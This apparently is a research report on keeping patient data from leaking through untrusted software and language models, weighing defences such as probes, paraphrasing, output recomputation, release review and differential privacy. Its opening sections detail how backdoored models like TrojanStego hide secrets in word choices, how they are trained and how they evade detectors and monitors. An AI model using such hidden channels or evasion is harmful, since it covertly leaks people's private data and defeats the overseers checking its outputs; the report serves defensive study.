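As a toy example, suppose the attacker has numbered 16 diagnoses from 0 to 15. The patient has diagnosis 6, which is 0110 in binary. At four points in the letter, the model can choose between two words that mean much the same:

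| Bit to send | Even-numbered word (0) | Odd-numbered word (1) | Word the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | recovering | healing | recovering |
| 1 | well | nicely | nicely |
| 1 | resume | restart | restart |
| 0 | soon | shortly | soon |

The letter contains the sentence "The patient is recovering nicely and can restart work soon." The employer sees nothing odd, but the attacker looks up the four words and gets 0110.

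In TrojanStego, every token carries one bit, determined by which half of the vocabulary the token belongs to. To teach a model this rule, the researchers had the original model write about 400,000 sample replies, and at each step they blocked all tokens from the half that encoded the wrong bit. They then trained the model on these replies until it followed the rule without the blocking.

The attacker needs only the vocabulary list to decode a reply. Meier and colleagues also tried a code in which the model's most likely token meant 1 and a less likely one meant 0. To decode this second code, the attacker has to recalculate the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt. An attacker who didn't know the secret in the prompt did no better than chance.

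### Bits per word and the quality of the text

Splitting the vocabulary into more groups lets the model send data faster. With *n* groups, each token carries log₂(*n*) bits, but the model must choose from only 1/*n* of its vocabulary. Two groups give one bit per token and rule out half the vocabulary, while 1,024 groups give 10 bits per token but leave the model fewer than one token in a thousand to choose from.

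The cost in quality depends on how many good choices the model has. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use a standard result that hidden messages can carry no more information than the entropy of the text. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

When two words are equally likely to come next, the choice between them carries one bit, so the model can send a bit there without changing how it normally writes. If one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, and a model that sends a full bit there must pick the unlikely word more often than it normally would. TrojanStego sends a full bit with every token by choosing from one half of the vocabulary for a 0 and the other half for a 1, even where only one token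 fits. Readers noticed misspellings and strange capital letters where the fitting token was in the half that stood for the other bit.

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue that text can carry hidden data at much higher rates without this showing up in statistics about the text. In their example, sending 10 bits per token shifts the model's word probabilities by as little as 0.038 bits per token, less than they would expect from ordinary fine-tuning. But they assume that the required word always has a 30% probability. With the 1,024 groups needed to send 10 bits, even the most likely word in the required group would usually have a much lower probability, so text quality would suffer more.

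### What the TrojanStego models leaked

Meier and colleagues altered two models with eight billion weights each, Llama 3 and Ministral. Each secret was four lower-case letters, which the model encoded as 32 bits. They tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows how often they recovered all 32 bits of a secret that the model had not seen in training.

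| Model | One reply, familiar prompt | One reply, new prompt | Three replies, familiar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 87.4% | 56.1% | 100% |
| Llama, LoRA | 89.9% | 26.7% | 97% |
| Ministral, full fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.7% | 97% |
| Ministral, LoRA | 65.9% | 15.2% | 87% |

The paper's main results are 87% recovery from one reply and over 97% from three replies that carry the same secret, with the attacker taking a majority vote on each bit. Both figures are for requests the model was trained on, so they apply best to an attacker who knows what the victim will use the model for.

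These secrets were easy to steal. Each was four lower-case letters, which allow only 456,976 combinations, so its 32 bits carried less than 19 bits of information. Each secret also followed the label "Key" at the start of the prompt. When the researchers put it in the middle of a long unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%. If errors are independent, only about one reply in 57,000 would have all 32 bits right at that rate, though an attacker could combine many replies. Accuracy also fell for secrets longer than 32 bits, which the models had not been trained on.

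Encoding which of 1,000 diagnoses a patient has would take only ten tokens, but the model would first have to find the diagnosis in the patient's file, which the experiments did not test.

The altered models did worse on some standard tests. With full fine-tuning, Llama's scores fell 11.3% on two tests of knowledge and reasoning but stayed about the same on two others. On a test of following exact instructions, Llama's score fell by up to 19.4% and Ministral's by up to 55.3%.

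An attacker can avoid much of this loss by mixing ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data. When Westphal and colleagues made these a quarter of the data, the average loss on four tests for Llama trained with LoRA fell from 9–18 percentage points to 3–7, depending on the code. The model still leaked secrets at least as reliably as it did without them. A clinic that saw only a small drop might attribute it to the model's specialisation in medical letters.

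### Whether people notice

Meier and colleagues tested whether people could spot replies from their altered models. Three readers judged 100 pairs of replies, each with one from an altered model, and 200 single replies, half of them altered. By majority vote, they picked the altered reply in 91% of the Llama pairs and 86% of the Ministral pairs, and judged single replies correctly 79% of the time for Llama and 80% for Ministral. These results give reason to doubt the researchers' claim that their models can evade human detection.

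The researchers rightly point out that the readers knew some replies might be altered, whereas an ordinary user would have no such warning. But they did not test readers without a warning, so their claim about evading people remains unproven. The length of the replies may also have given readers a clue that a careful attacker would remove. The altered models wrote much shorter replies, about 147 tokens instead of 235 for Llama, because the researchers had limited the length of the training examples.

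The clinic could therefore train staff to look for odd wording, but it should expect them to miss some altered letters and suspect some unaltered ones. A reader who spots an altered letter also doesn't know what it reveals.

Anyone who suspects TrojanStego's odd-even rule can use software to decode its messages. The clinic could decode its own letters and search them for patient data. To prevent this, Westphal and colleagues split the vocabulary according to a secret random number. Without the number, a defender finds it much harder to work out which tokens mean 0 and which mean 1.

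### Detecting the secret inside the model

A model that spells out a secret through its choice of words has to keep track of the secret as it writes. An honest model has less reason to. Westphal and colleagues look for this difference in the model's internal activity, the numbers that each of its layers calculates for each token. The test has four steps:

1. The defender puts a different made-up secret into each of a thousand or more prompts.
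2. The model answers the prompts while software records its internal activity.
3. The defender trains a "probe", a simple statistical model, to predict the secret from the activity, and tests it on answers it has not seen.
4. The defender repeats the process with the original model, before anyone fine-tuned it. If the probe does clearly better on the fine-tuned model, that model is suspect.

The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's code. Comparing the wording of the two models' replies would be less useful, because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes.

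In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tried the test on five altered models from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 8 to 14 billion weights. They used two probes, a linear one and a small neural network. To limit false alarms, they flagged a model only if the probe scored above the original model's normal range at every layer they checked. Each probe missed one model, but together they caught all five.

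Attackers can train models to evade such detectors, but the researchers restored detection by changing the test prompts. Their usual prompts varied widely in wording, which can obscure the secret's traces in the model's activity. They replaced these with prompts that differed only in the bracketed words of one sentence, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" The secret became easier to read from the activity as the share of these prompts in a batch of 2,000 rose, and both probes then detected all five evasive models. During this test, the models still sent the whole secret correctly in 52% to 77% of replies.

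The comparison with the original model is still essential, because the probes could recover much of the secret even from the original models when the researchers kept the whole prompt fixed and changed only the secret.

A clinic that runs a downloaded model can do this test before using it, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity. The clinic also needs a trusted original model, which it may not have if the attacker trained the model from scratch. The experiments covered only one kind of attack, with secrets of four characters.

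### Rewriting the text

The clinic could have a second, trusted model paraphrase each letter before sending it. If the paraphraser replaces a token, the new token has about an even chance of carrying the wrong bit. If it adds or removes a token, every later bit shifts position.

Light editing may not remove the hidden data, because a TrojanStego model can repeat the secret throughout its reply and the attacker needs only one untouched stretch of 32 tokens. Meier and colleagues recovered about 98% of the bits correctly from the second group of 32 tokens in the Llama models' replies, and about 96% from the third. They conclude that a defence needs substantial paraphrasing, but they did not test a paraphraser.

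A message can also survive paraphrasing if it is hidden in the meaning of the text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. A faithful paraphrase would probably keep the tone and so still reveal the applicant's nationality. A medical model could similarly send data by choosing which symptoms to mention first.

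Heavier rewriting removes more hidden data but can also damage the letter. Anwar and colleagues warn that a paraphraser may drop legitimate content, and in a medical letter that could be a dose or an allergy. Someone at the clinic would have to check each rewritten letter against the patient's file. The paraphraser should see only the draft, because if it also reads the file, its wording could leak data.

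### Short answers and fixed formats

The clinic can also give the model less to write. If the model fills in ten yes-or-no boxes and trusted software writes the letter from them, the model can send at most 10 bits through its answers. That is too little to leak a password in one letter, but enough to identify one of 1,000 diagnoses. The clinic would lose much of the benefit of using a language model.

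Keeping answers short also helps with honest models, which can leak secrets by accident. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret, and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN or something close to it. The PIN still slightly changed the probability of each number the model wrote.

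To exploit this, an observer needs the model's weights and the wording of the prompt around the PIN. For each candidate PIN *s*, the observer calculates

score(*s*) = the sum, over all the lists, of the average of log P(token | prompt containing *s*, earlier tokens),

and picks the PIN with the highest score. From about 20 lists per PIN, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities. The attack was much weaker on two other models, for which they recovered one of six PINs and none of six. For a downloaded model, the weights are often public.

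When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the lists were nearly identical regardless of the PIN, and a simpler version of the attack did no better than chance. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary writing. They gave five leading models a secret word and asked for a story. Another model matched the word to the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because the word had influenced the story's theme. The effect disappeared when the models wrote jokes.

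Both studies tested models that nobody had trained to leak. A hostile model could still use every choice that a short format leaves it.

### Checking where a model came from

In the TrojanStego scenario, the victim downloads an altered version of a well-known model from a stranger. The clinic can avoid this by getting the model from its original developer and checking the file's fingerprint against the one the developer publishes. It may then have to do without the specialised version it wanted.

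As with attested software, a matching fingerprint doesn't show what the model does, so the clinic still has to decide which developers it trusts.

If the clinic has already downloaded a specialised model, it can train the model further on harmless public examples. After about 1,500 such examples, Meier and colleagues could no longer recover any complete secret, and after 7,000 their decoding was no better than guessing. They warn that future attacks may withstand more training. Further training is also not a general remedy for altered models, since some leak more after training on private data.

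### Recomputing the output

If the clinic rents a server to run a trustworthy model, the server's host could still hide patient data in the model's replies by changing their wording. Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to detect this. They mainly wanted to catch thieves who hide a company's model weights in the model's replies, but the same check applies to patient data.

A language model's choice of words is random only in a limited sense. For each possible token *t*, the model calculates a probability pₜ. The software then uses a starting number, called a seed, to generate a random-looking number gₜ, and writes the token with the largest value of

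log pₜ + gₜ.

Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same text. A trusted server repeats the calculation for a random sample of replies and looks for tokens that differ. Checking a reply takes less computing than writing one, because the server already has the whole text and can check every position at once.

A repeat run never matches the original text perfectly, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token the model picks. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that repeat runs without tampering differed in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens across four models. An attacker can hide data among these differences.

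The check still helps a great deal against large thefts. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about a day without it. They assume that the host has no other channel, such as timing, and can't predict which replies the trusted server will check.

Patient data is small enough to leak much sooner. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues look for hidden data by combining evidence from many replies. Their method caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 replies. But on one model, an attacker who knew the seed sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 replies without being detected. At that rate, sending a 128-bit key takes about 4,200 tokens, and sending a yes-or-no diagnosis takes about 33.

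The clinic's own trusted software should choose the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that the choice of seed can carry a message even if the model and the software are unchanged. Recomputing the text with the same seed would not detect this.

Recomputation doesn't help if the declared model was itself altered to leak data. The trusted server would load the same altered weights, receive the same patient's file and seed, and produce "nicely" and "restart" again. The two texts would match because this model normally hides the diagnosis. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that leaks as part of its intended behaviour. Recomputing the letter with a different model that doesn't leak wouldn't solve this, because two such models would also produce different words.

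## Reviewing results and adding noise before release

A sandbox can block every channel except the result it has to deliver. If anyone besides the clinic will receive that result, the clinic can have people review it first, or have trusted software add noise that hides each patient's effect on it.

### How research environments check results

A secure research environment lets approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking them away. Researchers can take out only results that pass a release review, also called an airlock. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, describe the five conditions that these environments try to meet, known as the Five Safes:

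- Safe people: researchers agree not to identify anyone or share their access.
- Safe projects: the research is an appropriate use of the data and benefits the public.
- Safe settings: the data stays in a secure environment with restricted access.
- Safe data: the environment controls how much detail the records contain, for example by removing names.
- Safe outputs: staff check every result before it leaves.

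An environment judges the five together, so strict control of people and settings can make up for very sensitive data.

The checkers are trained staff who work independently of the researcher and know how to handle tables and regressions (formulas fitted to data). *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) lists some of their rules. Each cell of a table must cover a minimum number of people, and a regression usually needs at least 10 more records than fitted parameters. Checkers also look for zeros because, for example, a zero under "non-carriers" for one village reveals that every patient from that village carries the variant. They apply these rules with judgement, since some zeros are harmless or scientifically important.

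These rules work well against honest mistakes, but a hostile worker can follow all of them and still leak data. Suppose the biotechnology company's program produces a table of 20 large counts. By adding one where needed, it can make each count odd or even to send one bit. The table then carries 20 bits, enough to reveal two patients' diagnoses. The clinic could prevent this by recalculating the table with its own software, but only if it knows the formula.

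### Why trained models are harder to check

A reviewer can't check a model's millions of weights by reading them, as they would a table. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 research environments in the UK and six elsewhere, and found that none had mature methods for checking models. Some types of model have to store training records to work, and a researcher who exports one may not realise that the file contains patients' data.

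Jefferson and colleagues also consider researchers who hide data on purpose. A large model file that nobody can read has plenty of room for hidden data, whereas tables and charts had little.

A UK project called GRAIMATTER, which Jefferson also led, published recommendations for checking models in 2022. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Staff should keep some records back from the researchers and use them to simulate attacks on the model before it leaves the environment. They shouldn't rely only on average results, and should report the uncertainty where they can. The project also suggests a simple check that the model file is orders of magnitude smaller than its training data.

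*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for this work. Before training, SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups, and the usual software allows a group of one patient. Staff can set a higher minimum. After training, SACRO-ML runs attacks on the model and writes a report for the checkers.

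One of its attacks guesses a missing value in a patient's record, such as smoking status, by trying every possible value and choosing the one that makes the model most confident. A useful model will allow some correct guesses about anyone, so the tool reports a leak only if the attack works better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it.

### Testing whether a model reveals its training data

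The most widely studied test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the clinic trained its model only on patients with one disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

Models tend to make smaller errors on records they have seen before. But some records are easy to predict anyway, so a small error proves little by itself. The likelihood ratio attack, which SACRO-ML includes, corrects for this:

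1. The tester trains many similar models, some with the patient's record and some without it.
2. The tester measures the error of each model on that record, which gives two ranges of typical errors.
3. The tester measures the error of the model under review and calculates

ratio = P(this error | record in training) / P(this error | record not in training).

4. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the tester flags the record as a likely member.

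The tester knows which records were in the training data, so it is easy to count the correct flags and the false ones.

Preen and Smith note that this attack typically requires 50 to 100 extra models. They looked for warning signs that take less computation to check in models built from decision trees. They found that the same settings were risky across different datasets, so an environment can reject some models without running the attack on them. They stress that rejecting a model as risky is very different from showing that another one is safe.

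SACRO-ML also includes a "worst-case" attack, which learns from the model's outputs on records already known to be in or out of its training data. A real attacker would rarely have this information. Smith and colleagues include the attack because attacks improve, and an environment can't recall a model after releasing it.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the clinic tests a model on 1,000 training records with an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If the model leaks nothing, the clinic should expect about one flag by chance. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that three or more flags would occur 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the clinic therefore needs at least four flags to have evidence of a leak.

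The test can therefore miss a small number of exposed patients. The table shows how many of the 1,000 records must leak before the test has a 95% chance of producing four flags.

| Share of leaking records that the attack catches | Leaking records needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| All | About 7 |
| Half | About 14 |
| One in ten | About 68 |

If the clinic runs the test and gets one flag, up to three patients could still be exposed, even if the attack catches every leaking record. A weaker attack could leave many more exposed.

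Testing more records doesn't solve this. With 100,000 records, the smallest share of leaking records that the test can detect is much lower, but it still amounts to about 36 people.

An average can also hide the patients at greatest risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of the records overall, but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They want testers to report results for the most exposed records and to state the smallest leak each test could have found. Testers can measure leakage by planting made-up records, called canaries, in the training data and counting how many the attack finds. This method assumes that real patients' records leak in the same way as the canaries.

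### The European draft guidelines

These small numbers matter in EU law, because data protection rules stop applying to a release only if it is anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of how to judge this. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a release is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

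- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to the same person in another dataset.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person that they couldn't have learned from the population at large.

A release that fails one of these needs further analysis, and may still turn out to be anonymous.

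The No Inference criterion matters most for models. One way to check it is to produce the release twice, with and without one patient's records. If an inference about that patient works only with the version that includes those records, it depends on the patient's own data. Membership inference tests approximate this comparison for many patients at once.

The EDPB considers an attack successful if it confidently identifies even one person in a large dataset. It doesn't count lucky guesses, such as getting one salary right without knowing whose it is. A test that needs seven leaking records to detect a problem therefore can't rule out that an attacker could identify one patient.

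The guidelines are not yet final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and Brännvall and colleagues still treated the text as a draft in November. The final version should replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, organisations should document their tests, but it doesn't explain how to show that a test works. Brännvall and colleagues, who replied to the consultation, want the EDPB to address this.

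Under the EU's law on the European Health Data Space, the bodies that give researchers access to health records must review each download and release only non-personal data.

### Data that a hostile program has hidden

Release tests look for models that remember patients by accident. They would probably miss most data that a hostile training program hides on purpose.

The best-established membership tests use only a model's answers. If the program encrypts patient records and stores them in the last digits of the weights, the answers barely change, so the tests have nothing to detect. Inspecting the digits wouldn't help much either, because encrypted data and the last digits of ordinary weights both look random. The program could instead train the model to reveal data in response to made-up inputs. The checkers would have to guess those inputs, because they test the model on real patients'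 records, where it can behave normally.

Smith and colleagues report no test of SACRO-ML against a model built to hide data, so this conclusion rests on how the attacks work. Finding canaries in a model's answers shows only that the test can detect leaks of that kind, so canaries don't settle whether the conclusion is right.

Comparing models trained with and without one patient's record has a similar weakness. Removing a record changes many weights even in honest training, and a checker without the company's key couldn't tell those changes from ones caused by hidden encrypted records. The company could still decrypt the records, so by the EDPB's reasoning the model would contain personal data for the company, even if it looked anonymous to everyone else.

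Capping file size would limit how much data someone can hide in a model, though even a small model has room for a key. Jefferson and colleagues suggest that experts inspect the training code, which might reveal the hiding method. But neither measure limits what an unknown method could reveal about one patient.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit of that kind. It requires that the chance of any result stay almost the same whether or not one person's data is included. Let D be the clinic's records, D′ the same records without one patient, and F the process that produces the result. F is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

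Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), allows a small exception to the limit, and many systems set it to zero.

With δ at zero, the formula limits what anyone can learn about whether a patient was in the data. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds of presence by

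odds after = odds before × Pr[result | present] / Pr[result | absent],

and the fraction can't exceed e^ε. Suppose an observer starts with even odds, a 50% belief that the patient was included. At ε = 1, the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.718:1, which is a belief of about 73%. A belief of 1% can rise to at most 2.67%. At ε = 0.1, an even belief can reach only 52.5%, but at ε = 5 it can reach 99.3%.

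The limit holds whatever the observer already knows and however cleverly they analyse the result. It also applies to encrypted messages, because decrypting a result can't remove the noise added to it.

There is no agreed safe value of ε. Brännvall and colleagues report guidance from the US standards agency NIST that values below 1 are considered reasonable, that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that values at the higher end of that range don't always provide meaningful protection.

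Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. If a study shows that a variant causes a disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about any carrier, including those who weren't in the study. In genetic data, a sister's record can also reveal something about a patient whose own record is missing.

### A noisy average

Suppose the clinic wants to publish the average number of days its 1,000 patients spent in hospital last year. The number of patients is public, and the true average is 4.2 days.

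Trusted software first clips each patient's total to between 0 and 30 days, so a stay of 45 days counts as 30. One patient can then change the sum by at most 30. The software adds random noise to the sum from a Laplace distribution, which favours small values but sometimes produces large ones. Its standard deviation is

√2 × (largest effect of one patient) / ε.

At ε = 1, the typical error in the sum is √2 × 30, or about 42 days. Dividing the noisy sum by 1,000 patients reduces the typical error to 0.042 days, so the clinic might publish an average of 4.17 or 4.25 days. With only 20 patients, the typical error would be 2.1 days, and the result would be almost useless.

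Clipping also adds error. If one patient spent 200 days in hospital, counting this as 30 lowers the average by 0.17 days, four times the typical noise. Raising the limit to 200 days would avoid this error but increase the typical noise to 0.28 days. The clinic has to choose the limit without looking at the records, since a limit based on the longest stay would reveal something about the patient who had it.

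The biotechnology company's program can't be trusted to clip the values or add the noise. Without clipping, it could report a million days for one patient and zero for everyone else, and the noise would be far too small to hide the difference. If it added the noise itself, it could use encrypted patient data instead of random numbers. Four digits of false noise are enough to encode a diagnosis, and nobody without the key could distinguish them from real noise.

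### Airavat

*Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues, 2010) lets an untrusted program examine each record but leaves clipping, adding up and adding noise to trusted code. It uses MapReduce, a common way to process large datasets on many machines. A "mapper" turns each record into one or more numbers, and a "reducer" combines them, for example by adding them up. The company can write the mapper but has to choose a reducer from a trusted set.

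The company declares in advance the range of numbers its mapper will produce. If the mapper produces a number outside that range, Airavat replaces it with one inside, typically the midpoint. Airavat then adds enough noise to hide the largest number in the range.

This works only if each patient affects only their own numbers. If a mapper could store what it had read, then after reading one patient's record it could report 30 instead of 0 for all 999 others. Every number would be within the range, but the sum would change by almost 30,000, and noise of about 42 wouldn't hide that. To prevent this, Airavat modifies the Java software that runs the mapper to stop it from carrying information from one record to the next. If the mapper tries to do so, Airavat no longer releases the result as differentially private.

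Roy and colleagues block several other ways to send data through the result:

- The company must declare how many numbers it wants, and Airavat adds or removes results to match.
- Airavat never publishes labels that an untrusted mapper wrote, because a label can contain any text. The company can ask how many patients had asthma, but can't ask for a list of all diagnoses.
- Airavat doesn't tell the company when the mapper goes outside its range, since the warning would itself reveal something. An honest company that declares the wrong range gets a bad answer and no explanation.

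In tests on 100 rented machines, Airavat added up to about 32% to the running time. Sorting articles by topic reached 95% accuracy only with ε above 0.6, while grouping similar charts exceeded 90% with ε above 0.5. A film recommender had a typical error of about 0.97 stars, compared with 0.95 for Netflix's own system on its full dataset. But this needed ε = 5, which allows a belief held at 50% to rise to 99.3%.

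Text results were much harder to release. The researchers used a trusted mapper to publish common search queries from AOL, an internet company, but could release fewer than 1% of the distinct queries. Most were too rare to publish without risking somebody's privacy.

Airavat relies on the cloud provider being honest, so it doesn't protect the clinic from a hostile one. It also leaves some timing channels open. A mapper can leak one bit by running forever, and its running time can affect the bill. Roy and colleagues suggest charging in multiples of $10 and sending bills monthly, which slows Lampson's billing channel but doesn't close it.

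### GUPT

Many programs don't fit Airavat's design because they need to compare records with each other. *GUPT*, by Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues (2012), applies differential privacy to programs that weren't designed for it. It splits the records into blocks and runs the whole program separately on each one. Trusted software then clips the answers, averages them and adds noise.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and divides them into 100 blocks. Each patient is in one block, so a patient's record can change only one of the 100 answers. If the answers range from 0 to 30 days, the average can change by at most 0.3 days. This limit holds whatever the program does inside a block, including comparing patients or storing what it has read, as long as it can't pass anything to another block.

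This freedom reduces accuracy. At ε = 1, the typical noise is 0.42 days. Clipping each patient's value directly, as in the earlier example, would reduce it to 0.004 days for the same 10,000 patients. Using more blocks reduces the noise but leaves fewer patients in each block. A program that studies a variant found in one person in 1,000 would find no carriers in most blocks of 100 patients.

The answers must also make sense when averaged. This works for a percentage or a set of coefficients, but not for a written report.

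### Repeated questions and the privacy budget

Noise protects a patient less each time the clinic answers another question. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the company could average the answers and reduce the typical error tenfold. The company can also combine answers to different questions to reveal information about a patient.

The ε values of separate results add up, so a data owner can set a limit on their total, called the privacy budget. Airavat subtracts ε from this budget for each number it releases. When the budget runs out, Airavat can still run programs but no longer releases their results automatically.

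The clinic must then choose between a few accurate answers and many inaccurate ones. The table shows the typical error in the clinic's average hospital stay, assuming 1,000 patients, a total budget of 1, and the same 30-day limit for every question.

| Number of averages released | ε for each | Typical error in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 days |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 days |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.2 days |

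With 100 questions, the typical error is as large as the true average. The clinic can use less of the budget by dividing its patients into separate groups. If each patient belongs to only one ward, the clinic can publish an average for every ward and use no more of the budget than a single question would, though smaller wards will have noisier averages.

One company could use up the whole budget, so Roy and colleagues suggest giving each company its own share. The privacy loss from these shares still adds up if the companies compare their results. Once the budget is gone, the clinic can't restore it for the same records without weakening its promise to patients.

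The budget must also cover all of a patient's records. If a patient has 10 records and the noise is enough to hide only one, the patient's total effect may be ten times too large for the noise to hide. Airavat lets the data owner group records by patient and applies the range to each group.

Differential privacy doesn't protect secrets that many records share. Suppose every patient's file contains the same encryption key. A hostile mapper could report 30 for each patient if the key's first bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum would be about 30,000 or about 0, so the noise would not hide the bit. The clinic has to remove such secrets before the program runs.

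### Adding noise on a machine that someone else runs

If the clinic can't trust the host, it can run the noise software in a trusted execution environment and check it by remote attestation. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (Allen, Nori and colleagues, 2018) shows that this alone isn't enough.

Suppose the software counts patients in four age groups. It reads each record and then adds one to the right counter. The counters are encrypted in memory, but the host can see which one the software updates after reading each record. The host therefore learns which patients are in the same age group, and gets the exact counts before the software adds any noise. The software can prevent this by reading and rewriting all four counters for every record. Allen and colleagues extend the definition of differential privacy to cover the pattern of memory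 accesses as well as the result. Their version doesn't cover timing, though they say it could.

Alternatively, each person can add noise to their data before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server. Apple, Google and Microsoft have used this method. It needs no special hardware but is much less accurate, because the noise from every person adds up. For a count across a million people, the error is on the order of 1,000, compared with about 1/ε when one trusted program adds noise to the total.

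Google's confidential federated analytics uses attested machines to get the more accurate result. In 2025, Google described using it to find new words people type on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each phone encrypts its data and specifies which programs may process it. A server can decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment running one of those programs, and the program adds noise before releasing the common words. Google publishes the code so outsiders can check what it does.

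Airavat does not accept a result such as a list of words from an untrusted program, since a hostile program could invent a word that contains somebody's data. Google's system avoids this problem by using public code, but the biotechnology company wants to keep its program secret. The clinic would have to put that program in a sandbox and let it pass only numbers to the trusted noise software. The clinic would also depend on the attestation being genuine, because a host that can forge an attestation report could run the same analysis without the noise.
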